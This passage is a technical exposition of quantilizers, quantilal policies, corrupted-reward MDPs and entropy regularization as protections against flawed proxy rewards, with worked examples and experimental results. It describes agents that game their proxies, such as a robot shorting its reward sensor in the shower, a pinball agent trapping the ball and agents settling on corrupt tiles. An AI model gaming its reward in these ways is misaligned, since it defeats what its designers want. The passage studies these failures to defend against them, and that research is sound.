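Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills was supposed to reach the finish line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the true objective was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it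 can bounce indefinitely.

The base distribution came from recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 attempts), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score and trained a neural network to copy the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. He compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

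The maximizer exploited the proxy in every task. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizer on the true objective in all three tasks.

The results against plain imitation were much weaker. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the maximizer but not of the imitator.

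This pattern doesn't match the theory. Quantilizers had a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because it was the only task in which the hidden part of the value was never positive. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and that the networks copied those samples imperfectly. This could be a serious problem, since the top 1% is about 38 recordings in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not even clearly raise the game score, so the networks may not have learned to play like the better players.

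Hopper also had a helpful proxy. Among the human players, leaning forward correlated with doing well, and the recordings with the highest proxy scores also did better on the true objective. A quantilizer can improve on imitation only if the proxy is informative about the behaviour in the base distribution. The experiments give some support to this, but three tasks and five training runs per setting are limited evidence about quantilizers in general.

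### When the fraction is wrong

Even with a reasonable base distribution, a quantilizer can fail because q is too large or too small. Suppose ten of the 1,000 plans are exploits and have the ten highest scores. With q = 1, the agent picks an exploit 1% of the time, but most of its choices are mediocre. With q = 0.1, it picks an exploit 10% of the time. With q = 0.01, it draws only from the ten exploits and does harm every time. The guarantee allows this because it only limits the risk to 1/q = 100 times the base distribution's 1%, which is 100%.

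There may also be no good value of q. If every plan with a high score is harmful, a quantilizer will choose either mediocre plans or harmful ones. No way of sampling from the top plans will fix this, because the problem is in the proxy. The designers can't easily tell whether a good value of q exists, because they can't see the harms that the proxy misses.

One suggested alternative is to draw from the plans that score within, say, 10% of the maximum. This avoids mediocre plans, but it has no probability-ratio cap, and a single exploit can exclude every sound plan. If the sound plans score up to 10 and the exploit scores 1,000, only the exploit is within 10% of the maximum, so the agent always picks it.

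The alternative works better if the designers limit the score. Suppose they ask for one paperclip, give no credit for more than one, and leave steel and simple tools within the agent's reach. The designers can be fairly confident that a safe plan exists, because they could carry it out themselves. There are probably many similar plans, and no exploit can score far above them. This would also help a quantilizer, because safe plans would make up more of its top fraction. But much of the safety comes from choosing an easy task with a limited goal, which is not possible for everything people want from an AI system.

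### Quantilizing over all possible strategies

A more fundamental objection is that a quantilizer is really a maximizer with a limit on the length of its output. The argument uses a base distribution over all strategies that favours short ones, where length is the number of bits needed to write a strategy as computer code.

A maximizer that can output only n bits has roughly 2ⁿ strategies to choose from, so the best of them has a base probability of about 1/2ⁿ or more. A quantilizer with q of about 1/2ⁿ will pick this strategy or one that scores at least as high.

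The argument also works in the other direction. A computer can generate a long list of strategies that imitates random draws from the base distribution. The first few times 2ⁿ entries will almost certainly include a strategy from the quantilizer's top fraction. Writing down its position takes only slightly more than n bits, so a maximizer with that much output can find the strategy and tell a machine to run it. AI safety researchers doubt that limiting an AI's output is enough to make it safe, so by this argument quantilizing isn't enough either.

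But the two agents match only in their proxy scores, which is little evidence that their hidden costs are similar. Suppose an exploit takes 20 bits to describe and has a base probability of about one in a million. A maximizer with 20 bits of output picks the exploit every time if it has the highest score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it at most once in 100,000 times. This quantilizer scores about as well as a maximizer with only three or four bits of output. The base distribution can also cover something other than all possible programs, such as human actions, and people may almost never use a strategy that is easy to write as code.

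The objection is much stronger when q is tiny. If people would solve a problem once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer that reliably solves it needs a q of about one in a billion. The cap then allows it to choose with certainty an exploit that people would choose just as rarely. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough.

### Cutting off the very top

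If exploits tend to have the highest scores, discarding the top few percent as well seems natural. In a 2023 question listed in *Quantilization*, LessWrong's index of forum posts on the subject, Alex Altair asks why quantilizers don't do this. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* proposes drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top 10%.

With the 1,000 plans, this means drawing from those ranked 51st to 150th. The agent then never picks an exploit ranked first, but 50 of the plans in the new range fail the acceptance threshold. If the agent draws only from the plans ranked 51st to 100th, all of them pass, but each plan's probability rises from 1% to 2%, so an exploit ranked 60th becomes twice as likely as under the ordinary quantilizer.

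The worst-case guarantee doesn't improve either. Sampling from a range that contains 10% of the base probability makes each action at most 10 times as likely as before, wherever the range lies in the ranking. An adversary who knows the range can put the hidden harm inside it, so moving the range down lowers the expected score without lowering the greatest possible hidden harm. *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* concludes that the change would probably make a real system safer, but a proof would need extra assumptions about the objective or the distribution of actions.

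One such assumption is that the worst errors are at the very top. The optimizer's curse gives some reason to believe this, since an error that raises an action's score also raises its rank. Another commenter doubts that cutting off the top would help much, expecting that in most cases where the top range contains bad actions, the lower range will too. Like always taking the 50th plan, cutting off the top relies on a guess about where the errors lie, but it keeps the cap because the agent still draws at random.

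### Many small choices

The cap applies to each draw, and an agent that works for a long time makes many draws. Suppose a harmful course of action takes ten steps, and people take each step independently with a probability of 10%. They complete the whole course once in 10 billion attempts on average. If the harmful step scores highest on the proxy each time, an agent that quantilizes every step with q = 0.1 always takes all ten steps. Quantilizing makes each step ten times as likely, which makes the whole course 10 billion times as likely.

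If the agent instead draws a complete ten-step course at once, with the same q, the cap applies to the whole course. The harmful course then has a probability of at most one in a billion, ten times its probability under the base distribution.

This protection makes the agent less effective. Suppose it plays two games, and in each it picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform. If the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8, it draws only numbers above 0.875 and its total score averages 1.875, but some pairs of numbers become 64 times as likely. If it instead draws once from the top eighth of all pairs, it accepts any pair that adds up to at least 1.5. No pair then becomes more than eight times as likely, but the average total falls to 1.67. The gap widens with more steps. If an agent takes ten independent steps and no sequence of actions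 may become more than 10 times as likely, dividing that limit evenly lets each action become only about 1.26 times as likely.

Separate draws are safe if the hidden harms of the steps add up. When each step does at most ten times as much harm as under the base distribution, so does the whole sequence. But checking each step separately can miss harm that depends on the combination of steps. In one far-fetched example, an agent buys or sells one share every minute, with a fair coin toss as its base distribution. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. At q = 0.5, no single trade becomes more than twice as likely, but the agent could still spell out any program through its trades.

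### Kosoy's version for Markov decision processes

In most long tasks, each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses next. A standard model of such tasks is the *finite Markov decision process*, which has a limited number of states and actions. The current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state gives a reward. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) adapts quantilizers to this setting.

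The adapted version compares how much time the agent spends in each state with how much time a trusted *reference policy* spends there, giving less weight to later steps. Write these shares of time as $Z_\pi(s)$ for the agent and $Z_\sigma(s)$ for the reference policy. Each state may carry a hidden penalty, and the designers assume that the average penalty under the reference policy is at most η. A *quantilal* policy maximizes

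$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)\,R(s) \;-\; \eta \,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

where R(s) is the visible reward. The second term is the largest average penalty that an adversary could impose, which it does by putting the whole penalty on the state where the agent most exceeds the reference policy. Because the ratio covers the agent's whole run, it doesn't multiply from step to step.

Suppose an agent can settle in an ordinary state with a reward of 5 or a rich state with a reward of 10, and the reference policy spends 1% of its time in the rich state. With η = 0.04, the hidden penalty in the rich state is at most 4, because a larger one would push the reference policy's average penalty above η. The agent should therefore settle in the rich state, which guarantees 6. With η = 0.06, the penalty could be 6 and the guarantee falls to 4, so the agent does better to follow the reference policy, which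 guarantees 5.05 − 0.06 = 4.99.

If there is a second rich state where the reference policy also spends 1% of its time, the agent can choose between the two with a coin toss. Its largest ratio then falls from 100 to 50, and with η = 0.06 its guarantee rises to 7. Neither rich state is worth settling in alone, but randomizing between them beats the reference policy. This is why a quantilal policy sometimes has to be random, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Everitt and colleagues also randomize over states, but without a reference policy.

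Finding a quantilal policy is not much harder than ordinary optimization. Kosoy proves that, with the usual geometric discounting of later rewards, an algorithm can find one exactly in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The algorithm requires a known model of how actions change the state, which an agent in a new environment wouldn't have.

It also assumes that each state has its own hidden penalty and that these penalties add up over time. The trading agent's harm depends on the whole sequence of trades, so each state would have to include the record of all trades so far. After 20 trades there would be more than a million possible records, and the number would double with every further trade.

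## Corrupted rewards: what has to be randomized

Kosoy's quantilal policy depends on a reference policy that the designers trust. An agent without one has only the rewards it observes, and some of those may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues find that randomness can help such an agent, but only if it randomizes over the states it gets reward from. Randomizing over actions or policies isn't enough, because different actions and policies can all lead to the same faulty reward.

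### True and observed rewards

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" uses a model called a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines the observed reward from the state and the true reward. The two rewards are equal in most states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it always observes a reward of 1 there. Because this error is the same on every visit, it doesn't average out as ordinary noise would.

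They measure an agent by its regret, which here means how much less true reward it collects per step, in the long run, than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start. A regret of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can guarantee low regret, because any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each environment with another in which a state with true reward r has 1 − r instead, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. Suppose baking cakes is worth 1 and showering 0 in one environment, and the reverse in the other. A robot that always bakes gets 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A robot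 that chooses by coin toss expects 0.5 in both, which is the best possible guarantee, without learning anything from its rewards.

### Limited corruption and plentiful reward

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most q states are corrupt. The designers may also know that certain states are uncorrupted, such as those where the agent is back in the lab. Observed and true rewards differ greatly in the shower and boat race examples, so the designers can't instead assume that the two are always close.

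They add three assumptions that make the environment easy. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap. It can also stay in any state, which they admit is rarely possible outside toy problems. Finally, reward is plentiful, meaning that for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward below δ. At least half of these states therefore have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth have 0.9 or more.

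Even in such an environment, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99. A Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximizes expected true reward can do just as badly. After exploring, it settles in whichever state looks best on that evidence. But the same observations also fit an environment in which that state is corrupt and nearly worthless, and the agent can't tell which environment it is in. This is a worst-case result, so an agent with reliable probabilities could still do well on average.

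### The regret of a random draw over states

Everitt and colleagues propose an even draw from the acceptable set, which here is the list of states with an observed reward of at least δ. The agent settles in the state it draws. Suppose there are N states, any of which might be corrupt, and $N_\delta$ of them are on the list. In the worst case, q of the listed states have a true reward of 0 and the rest have exactly δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is then at least

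$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{N_\delta}\right)$$

Because reward is plentiful, $N_\delta$ is at least (1 − δ)N. (Corruption could also hide a good state from the list, but each error used that way leaves one fewer to inflate a bad state, so the final bound still holds.) Substituting gives a guarantee of

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

A higher δ means that the sound states on the list are better, but it also shortens the list, so each corrupt state is a larger share of it. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/N}$, and the guarantee becomes $(1 - \sqrt{q/N})^2$. An agent that knows the true rewards gets at most 1 per step, so

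$$\text{regret} \leq 1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/N}\right)^2$$

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the best δ is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. With 1,000 states, at least 32 would pass the threshold, and at most one of them would be corrupt. The bound on the regret rises to 0.19 when 1% of the states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are.

They compare the draw with the random step in Quicksort, which makes that algorithm's worst case very unlikely. For a million items, the worst case takes roughly a trillion steps, compared with 20 million on average.

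The low regret depends on the scale of the rewards. A corrupt state is worth 0 at worst, so a 3% chance of choosing one lowers the expected reward by about 0.03 per step. The agent visits every state, including the corrupt ones, before it chooses one at random, so the random choice would not prevent any lasting harm that a single visit could do. The assumption that the agent can always get back to any other state rules out harm that leaves it trapped.

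### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the draw on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. At each step the agent could move to a neighbouring tile or stay put.

They compared the draw with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The *ε-greedy* version took a random action 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. The *softmax* version chose each action with a probability that rose exponentially with its estimated value. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table gives the average true reward, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets for the random draws. The last two rows are calculated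 from the tile values.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Random draw, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 (0.35) | 0.594 (0.43) | 0.738 (0.35) |
| Random draw, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 (0.27) | 0.621 (0.42) | 0.666 (0.39) |
| Random draw, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 (0.18) | 0.504 (0.45) | 0.765 (0.32) |
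| *Even draw from tiles that pass (calculated)* | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| *Settle on any tile at random (calculated)* | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Both versions of Q-learning did worse than an agent that picks a tile at random and stays there. The ε-greedy agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, because it soon returned whenever a random move took it off. The softmax agent wandered more, which lowered observed reward from about 0.92 to 0.67 without raising true reward much.

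The standard deviations for the random draw are large because the agent draws once and then stays. A run that settles on a goal tile earns about 0.9 per step, and one that settles on the corrupt tile earns about 0. With two goal tiles, an even draw from three tiles has a standard deviation of 0.42, almost exactly what the experiment found. If the agent instead divided its time among the tiles that pass, it would earn the same average with much less variation, apart from the steps spent moving between them, but it would be certain to visit the corrupt tile.

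The result for δ = 0.8 with one goal tile is harder to explain. The assumption of plentiful reward requires at least five of the 25 tiles to be worth 0.8 or more, and only one is, so the regret bound of 0.36 doesn't apply. This can't fully explain the result, because the goal tile and the corrupt tile pass all three thresholds and the empty tiles pass none. The choice of δ therefore shouldn't matter, and an even draw should average 0.45. An average of 0.049 means the agent ended up on the corrupt tile in roughly 19 runs out of 20. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varies with the number of goal tiles, but they don't explain why. The program may have explored or drawn in a way that favoured the corrupt tile.

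### Many actions that lead to one corrupt state

Random actions do even worse when many of them have the same result. Suppose an agent has 100 actions. One leads to a sound state with a reward of 0.9, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. No amount of randomness over actions gives the sound state more than a 1% chance. An agent that picks actions uniformly at random reaches the corrupt state 99% of the time, and an ε-greedy agent with 10% random actions reaches it 99.9% of the time. A softmax agent falls between 99% and 100%, because it favours actions with a higher observed reward.

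Everitt and colleagues generalize this example to show that the agent should randomize over states. With δ = 0.5, both states pass the threshold, so the agent chooses the sound state half the time. Its regret is 0.45, compared with about 0.89 or more for the others.

An entropy bonus has the same weakness, because it normally rewards spreading probability over actions. In a one-step choice with α = 1, it gives the sound state a probability of 0.9%. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) proposes rewarding the entropy of the next state instead. If each action has a certain result, this amounts to treating all actions that lead to the same state as one action, and the sound state's probability rises to 48%. But the agent still favours higher observed rewards, and at α = 0.01 the probability is below 0.01%. A draw from the states that pass a threshold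 avoids this problem because it ignores differences in reward above the threshold.

Baram and colleagues identify duplicate actions by training a model to predict, from two successive states, which actions could have led from one to the other. They tested the method in a building with four rooms, where the agent started in the bottom right corner and the goal was in the top left. The agent could move in all four directions, but the list of actions contained many copies of "right". As the number of copies grew, a standard agent with an entropy bonus stayed near the start and failed to reach the goal, while the agent that allowed for duplicates reached it. The experiment tested exploration with a correct reward, so it shows that duplicate actions can distort an entropy bonus, but not that the correction protects against exploits.

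Drawing over states has a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide what counts as one state. If a house has 1,000 states and the shower is one of them, the regret bound is 0.06. If the designers describe the robot's position more finely in the shower than elsewhere, so that 50 of the 1,000 states are in the shower, the bound rises to 0.40.

### Many policies that visit one corrupt state

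An agent usually can't earn a high reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose a whole policy. Drawing at random from the policies with high observed reward fails for the same reason as drawing over actions. If an agent can reach and leave one corrupt state in many ways, many policies will get their reward from it. Suppose 98 of the 100 best policies take different routes to the same corrupt state, while the other two each get their reward from a separate sound state. An even draw over the 100 then has a 98% chance of picking a policy that relies on the corrupt state.

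Everitt and colleagues repair this by tracking where each policy's reward comes from. A state's contribution to a policy is the share of time the policy spends there multiplied by the state's observed reward. A set of n states is a *value support* for the policy at level δ if each state in the set contributes at least δ/n. For example, if a policy spends a quarter of its time in each of four states, and two of them have an observed reward of 1, those two contribute 0.25 each and so form a value support at δ = 0.5.

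The agent gives each policy it might use a supporting set of states, and no two sets may share a state. It chooses the sets to cover as many states as possible, then draws a state at random from them and follows the policy that state supports. In the example with 100 policies, only one of the 98 that rely on the corrupt state can be included. If each of the three rewarding states can support a policy alone, the agent draws from three states, and its risk falls from 98% to about 33%.

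To see why this works in general, suppose policy i has a supporting set of $n_i$ states, of which $q_i$ are corrupt, and the sets contain n states in total. The agent chooses this policy with probability $n_i/n$ and then earns a true reward of at least $\delta(1 - q_i/n_i)$ per step. Since no corrupt state belongs to more than one set, adding up over the policies gives

$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,\delta\left(1 - \frac{q_i}{n_i}\right) \;\geq\; \delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{n}\right)$$

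This guarantee has the same form as the one for settling in one state but is often much weaker. If an agent must spend 90% of its time travelling through states with no reward, δ can't be higher than 0.1, and the regret bound is at least 0.9. The bound is this high partly because it compares the agent with one that earns 1 on every step, which no agent could do in such an environment.

The method is also impractical because the agent has to estimate the value of every policy. Even the grid of 25 tiles with five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic policies. Kosoy's algorithm avoids this search but requires a reference policy. The quantilal policy it produces is also simpler to carry out. According to *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, such a policy can choose each action from the current state alone under geometric discounting, whereas the value-support agent has to remember which policy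 it drew.

### Rewarding an agent for visiting many states

A more practical way to spread an agent's reward over different places is to add a bonus for *state entropy*, which measures how evenly the agent divides its time among states. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual entropy bonus for actions mostly adds small variations around a single favoured route, while a state entropy bonus encourages the agent to use several good routes.

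They prove that each bonus protects against a different kind of change in the rewards. With an action bonus, the worst change in a state depends on how the agent chooses actions there, while with a state bonus it depends on how much time the agent spends in each state overall. The guarantee for the state bonus includes a penalty of α times the gap between the maximum state entropy and the agent's. On a grid of 25 tiles, the penalty is 0 for an agent that divides its time evenly and 3.2α for one that stays on a single tile.

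Ashlag and colleagues trained agents to cross an empty grid and then changed the task. When they moved the goal to a random place, the action bonus helped, and adding a state bonus helped more, especially when the new goal was far from the old one. The state bonus also did much better when a large wall blocked part of the grid, but the action bonus alone did slightly better when they scattered small obstacles. They repeated the training 25 times and tested each agent for 200 episodes, so these results are better supported than those from a few runs.

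However, the reward was correct during training in all these tests, so there was no exploit for the agent to learn. An agent that trains with a corrupt tile and a small state bonus could still spend most of its time on that tile. A poor estimate of the bonus can also reduce randomness. When the estimate comes from a single run, the agent can maximize it by always taking the same long route, because that route visits the most states. In a robot-arm task, the state bonus lost its clear advantage over the action bonus when the estimate came from only four runs.

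### Identifying the corrupt states

An agent that can find out which rewards are wrong doesn't need to randomize. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can do this if it can learn about a state's reward from other states. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. If at most q states give false information, reports from more than 2q states are enough (three reports for one faulty state), because the majority must be right. A single report from a state known to be sound is also enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't allow these checks, because the agent observes the shower's reward only while standing in the shower.

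Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, look for errors using only the observed rewards. Instead of assuming that reward is plentiful, they assume that true rewards change gradually from state to state, while corrupt rewards stand out. The designers supply a measure of distance between states, and the true rewards of two states can differ by at most the distance between them. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they break this rule and removes the worst ones until no conflicts remain. It then gives each removed state the lowest reward consistent with the remaining states.

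The test used a small grid where the true reward was 10 at the goal and fell to 6 at the far edges. Two corners had an observed reward of 11 but a true reward of 6. Each corner was next to a tile worth 7, so the jump of 4 over a distance of 1 revealed the corruption. An ordinary agent went to a corrupt corner and earned a true reward of 48 per episode. The agent that removed corrupt states earned 64, the same as an agent given the true rewards, but it needed about 1.8 times as many training episodes. It also earned 64 on a second grid where the best route passed through corrupt tiles, although the proof assumes that some optimal policy avoids them.

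For this kind of error, detection works better than a random draw, which would still choose a corrupt state some of the time. But detection misses an exploit whose observed reward rises gradually. If the observed reward rises by 1 with each tile on the way to a harmful one, no pair of neighbouring tiles breaks the rule, and the algorithm leaves the harmful tile with the highest reward on the grid.

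## Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as protection against altered rewards

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning requires only a coefficient α for its entropy bonus, whereas an even draw requires a threshold and detecting corrupt states requires a measure of distance between them. A theorem also shows that maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus amounts to preparing for an adversary who may alter the rewards within certain limits. How much this helps against a flawed proxy depends on those limits, and the typical exploit falls outside them.

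### The softmax policy

Suppose an agent makes a single decision among n actions with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_n$. It chooses the probabilities $p_i$ that maximize

$$\sum_i p_i r_i \;-\; \alpha \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Consider moving a little probability from action j to action i. Per unit of probability moved, the expected reward changes by $r_i - r_j$, and the entropy bonus changes by $\alpha(\log p_j - \log p_i)$. At the best policy these changes cancel for every pair of actions, so $r_i - \alpha \log p_i$ has the same value V for all of them. Solving for $p_i$, and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

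$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}, \qquad V = \alpha \log \sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}$$

This is the *softmax policy*, and V is the objective's maximum value. Every action has a positive probability, because raising an action's probability from zero initially increases entropy at an unbounded rate.

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the theory with two actions, or "arms", worth 2 and 1. With α = 1, the formula gives the arms probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269.

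In a task with many steps, the same formula applies in each state, with $r_i$ replaced by the total the agent expects to collect after taking action $i$. That total includes later entropy bonuses, so the agent also gains by moving to states where it can keep its behaviour random.

### An adversary who alters the rewards

The uniform policy has entropy log n, and any other policy's entropy is lower by exactly its KL divergence from the uniform policy. Rewarding the agent by α for each unit of entropy is therefore the same as penalizing it by α for each unit of divergence, apart from a constant, α log n, that doesn't affect which policy is best.

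Now suppose that an adversary sees the agent's probabilities and replaces the rewards r with altered rewards r′ before the agent draws. The adversary may choose any r′ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{(r_i - r'_i)/\alpha} \;\leq\; 1$$

Cutting an action's reward makes its term larger than 1, so the adversary has to compensate by raising the reward of some other action.

To find the worst it can do, write $w_i$ for the i-th term of the sum, including the factor 1/n. The $w_i$ are positive and add up to at most 1, so they behave like shares of a budget, and the cut in action i's reward is $\alpha \log(n w_i)$. The agent's expected loss is

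$$\alpha \sum_i p_i \log(n w_i)$$

A standard result, Gibbs' inequality, says that this sum is largest when the shares match the agent's own probabilities, $w_i = p_i$. The lowest expected reward that the adversary can impose is therefore

$$\sum_i p_i r_i \;-\; \alpha \sum_i p_i \log(n p_i)$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the uniform policy. So the worst case equals the expected reward minus α times that divergence, and an agent that maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus also maximizes its worst case.

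For the two arms with α = 1, three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Average of the original rewards | α × divergence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Softmax (0.731, 0.269) | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the agent always takes arm 1, the adversary cuts that arm's reward by almost log 2, or 0.69. The adversary must raise arm 2's reward enormously to stay within the limit, but the agent doesn't benefit because it never takes arm 2. If the agent uses the softmax policy, the adversary cuts arm 1's reward by 0.38 and raises arm 2's by 0.62, which makes both arms worth 1.62. Every policy earns 1.62 from those rewards, so no policy can have a better worst case than the softmax policy.

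Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, plot how the adversary changes the rewards in a small grid where an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right towards the goal and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. The adversary becomes weaker as α decreases.

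### Which errors the robust set contains

The *robust set* consists of the altered rewards that the adversary may choose. If the true objective lies in this set, the agent is guaranteed to earn at least its worst-case value under that objective. But because the exponential function curves upwards, the limit on the adversary prevents it from lowering the plain average of the rewards over all n actions. If the proxy overrates one action and is right about all the others, the true objective has a lower average than the proxy, so it lies outside the set, however small the error and however large α is.

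Suppose arm 1 is worth 1.8 instead of 2, and arm 2 is worth 1 as stated. The softmax policy then averages 1.58, below the supposed worst case of 1.62, while an agent that always takes arm 1 gets 1.8.

The theorem does cover a proxy that overrates some actions if it underrates others by enough. In the three-answer example from the start, the proxy overrates C by 0.24 but underrates A by 0.28 and B by 0.12. The true values are outside the robust set at α = 0.1 and inside it once α reaches about 0.46. At that setting, the agent's average acceptability is guaranteed to be at least 0.59 and is in fact 0.63. This average is no better than picking one of the three answers with equal probability, and worse than the unoptimized generator's 0.74.

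The protection is also limited in size. No share $w_i$ can exceed 1, so no single action's reward can fall by more than α log n. This bound grows slowly with the number of actions, since log n is only 6.9 for 1,000 actions and 13.8 for a million. Protecting against a large loss therefore requires a large α.

In a variant of the 1,000-plan example, the scores run evenly from 0.01 to 10. All the scores are right except the highest, which belongs to an exploit with a true value of −100, so the error is 110.

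| α | Chance of the exploit | Average true value | Largest fall in one reward within the robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 0.13% | 5.3 | 138 |

Only α = 20 allows a fall of 110, and only if the other 999 plans are each worth about 5.6 more than their scores. Raising α to 20 raises the limit but makes the agent choose almost at random, with its most likely plan only 1.6 times as likely as its least likely. If the exploit's true value were −1,000,000, α would have to be about 145,000 to allow the fall. The agent would then draw almost uniformly from all the plans, and it would still average about −995.

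The best result in the table comes from α = 1, where the theorem gives no guarantee for an error of this size. The agent does well there because about 100 sound plans score within one point of the exploit and share the probability with it, as they do in an even draw. If the other plans had scored no higher than 5, the agent would have chosen the exploit 43% of the time at α = 1. A softmax policy's protection against a lone exploit depends on how many sound actions score nearly as well, which the theorem doesn't account for.

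Designers can enlarge the set by giving the adversary an extra allowance ε, as Ashlag and colleagues do. This raises the limit from 1 to $e^{\varepsilon/\alpha}$ and lowers the guaranteed value by ε. The larger set can include a lone exploit, but only with a much lower guaranteed value. For the exploit in the table with α = 1, ε has to be about 103, and the guaranteed value falls to about −95, although the agent actually averages 7.9. The guarantee is so low because it also covers much worse changes, such as smaller cuts to all the plans that the agent favours.

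### From forecasting to rewards

The argument began as a result about forecasting. A forecaster gives each possible outcome x a probability q(x) and receives a penalty of −log q(x) for the outcome that occurs. A forecaster who knows the true distribution does best by forecasting it, and the average penalty then equals its entropy, so the hardest distribution to forecast is the one with the most entropy. Eysenbach and Levine credit this equivalence to Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid's 2004 work on game theory and maximum entropy.

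Ten years later, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee applied similar reasoning to choice. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Ortega and Lee's work treats a single decision with a KL penalty as a game against an imaginary adversary, who is penalized for altering the rewards. Ortega and Lee also identified the *indifference* seen in the two-armed example: at the solution, all the actions the agent uses have equal altered rewards.

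In 2019, Eysenbach and Levine extended the forecasting result to tasks with many steps. Their adversary in effect forecasts the agent's actions. It assigns probability q to an action and adds −log q to that action's reward. This bonus is smaller for actions with a higher forecast probability, so a more predictable agent receives less reward.

The same paper gives another reason for an agent to act randomly when it doesn't know its task and keeps trying until it succeeds. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2. An agent that always looks left will never find the cookie if it is in the right jar. If the cookie is in jar i with probability $p_i$ and the agent looks there with probability $\pi_i$ on each attempt, it needs $\sum_i p_i/\pi_i$ attempts on average. This is lowest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to the square root of $p_i$,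 which is a softmax policy for the reward ½ log p. Here the agent should look left two times out of three, which takes 1.8 attempts on average. However, the calculation assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities on every attempt. An agent that remembers where it has looked can try left and then right, which takes 1.2 attempts on average. The calculation also counts only the number of failures, so it doesn't justify randomizing when a single failure is a disaster.

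In 2021, Eysenbach and Levine added a guarantee for changes in the environment's *dynamics*, the way actions change the state. Two other groups generalized the reward result in the same year, according to Brekelmans and colleagues. Hisham Husain and colleagues showed that any convex penalty on the policy, not just entropy, corresponds to an adversary that alters the reward, and they expressed the adversary's worst-case choice in terms of state values. Esther Derman and colleagues started instead from a set of errors the designer wants to guard against and derived the penalty that protects against them, along with practical algorithms.

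Brekelmans and colleagues then described the robust set explicitly for KL penalties and a broader family of divergences, including for tasks with many steps. When they include a trusted policy π₀, the adversary's limit uses an average weighted by π₀ instead of a plain average. One action's reward can then fall by at most α log(1/π₀(a)), so the agent can protect against larger errors in actions that the trusted policy rarely takes. This maximum again grows only logarithmically as the action becomes rarer, reaching 11.5α for an exploit that people choose once in 100,000 decisions.

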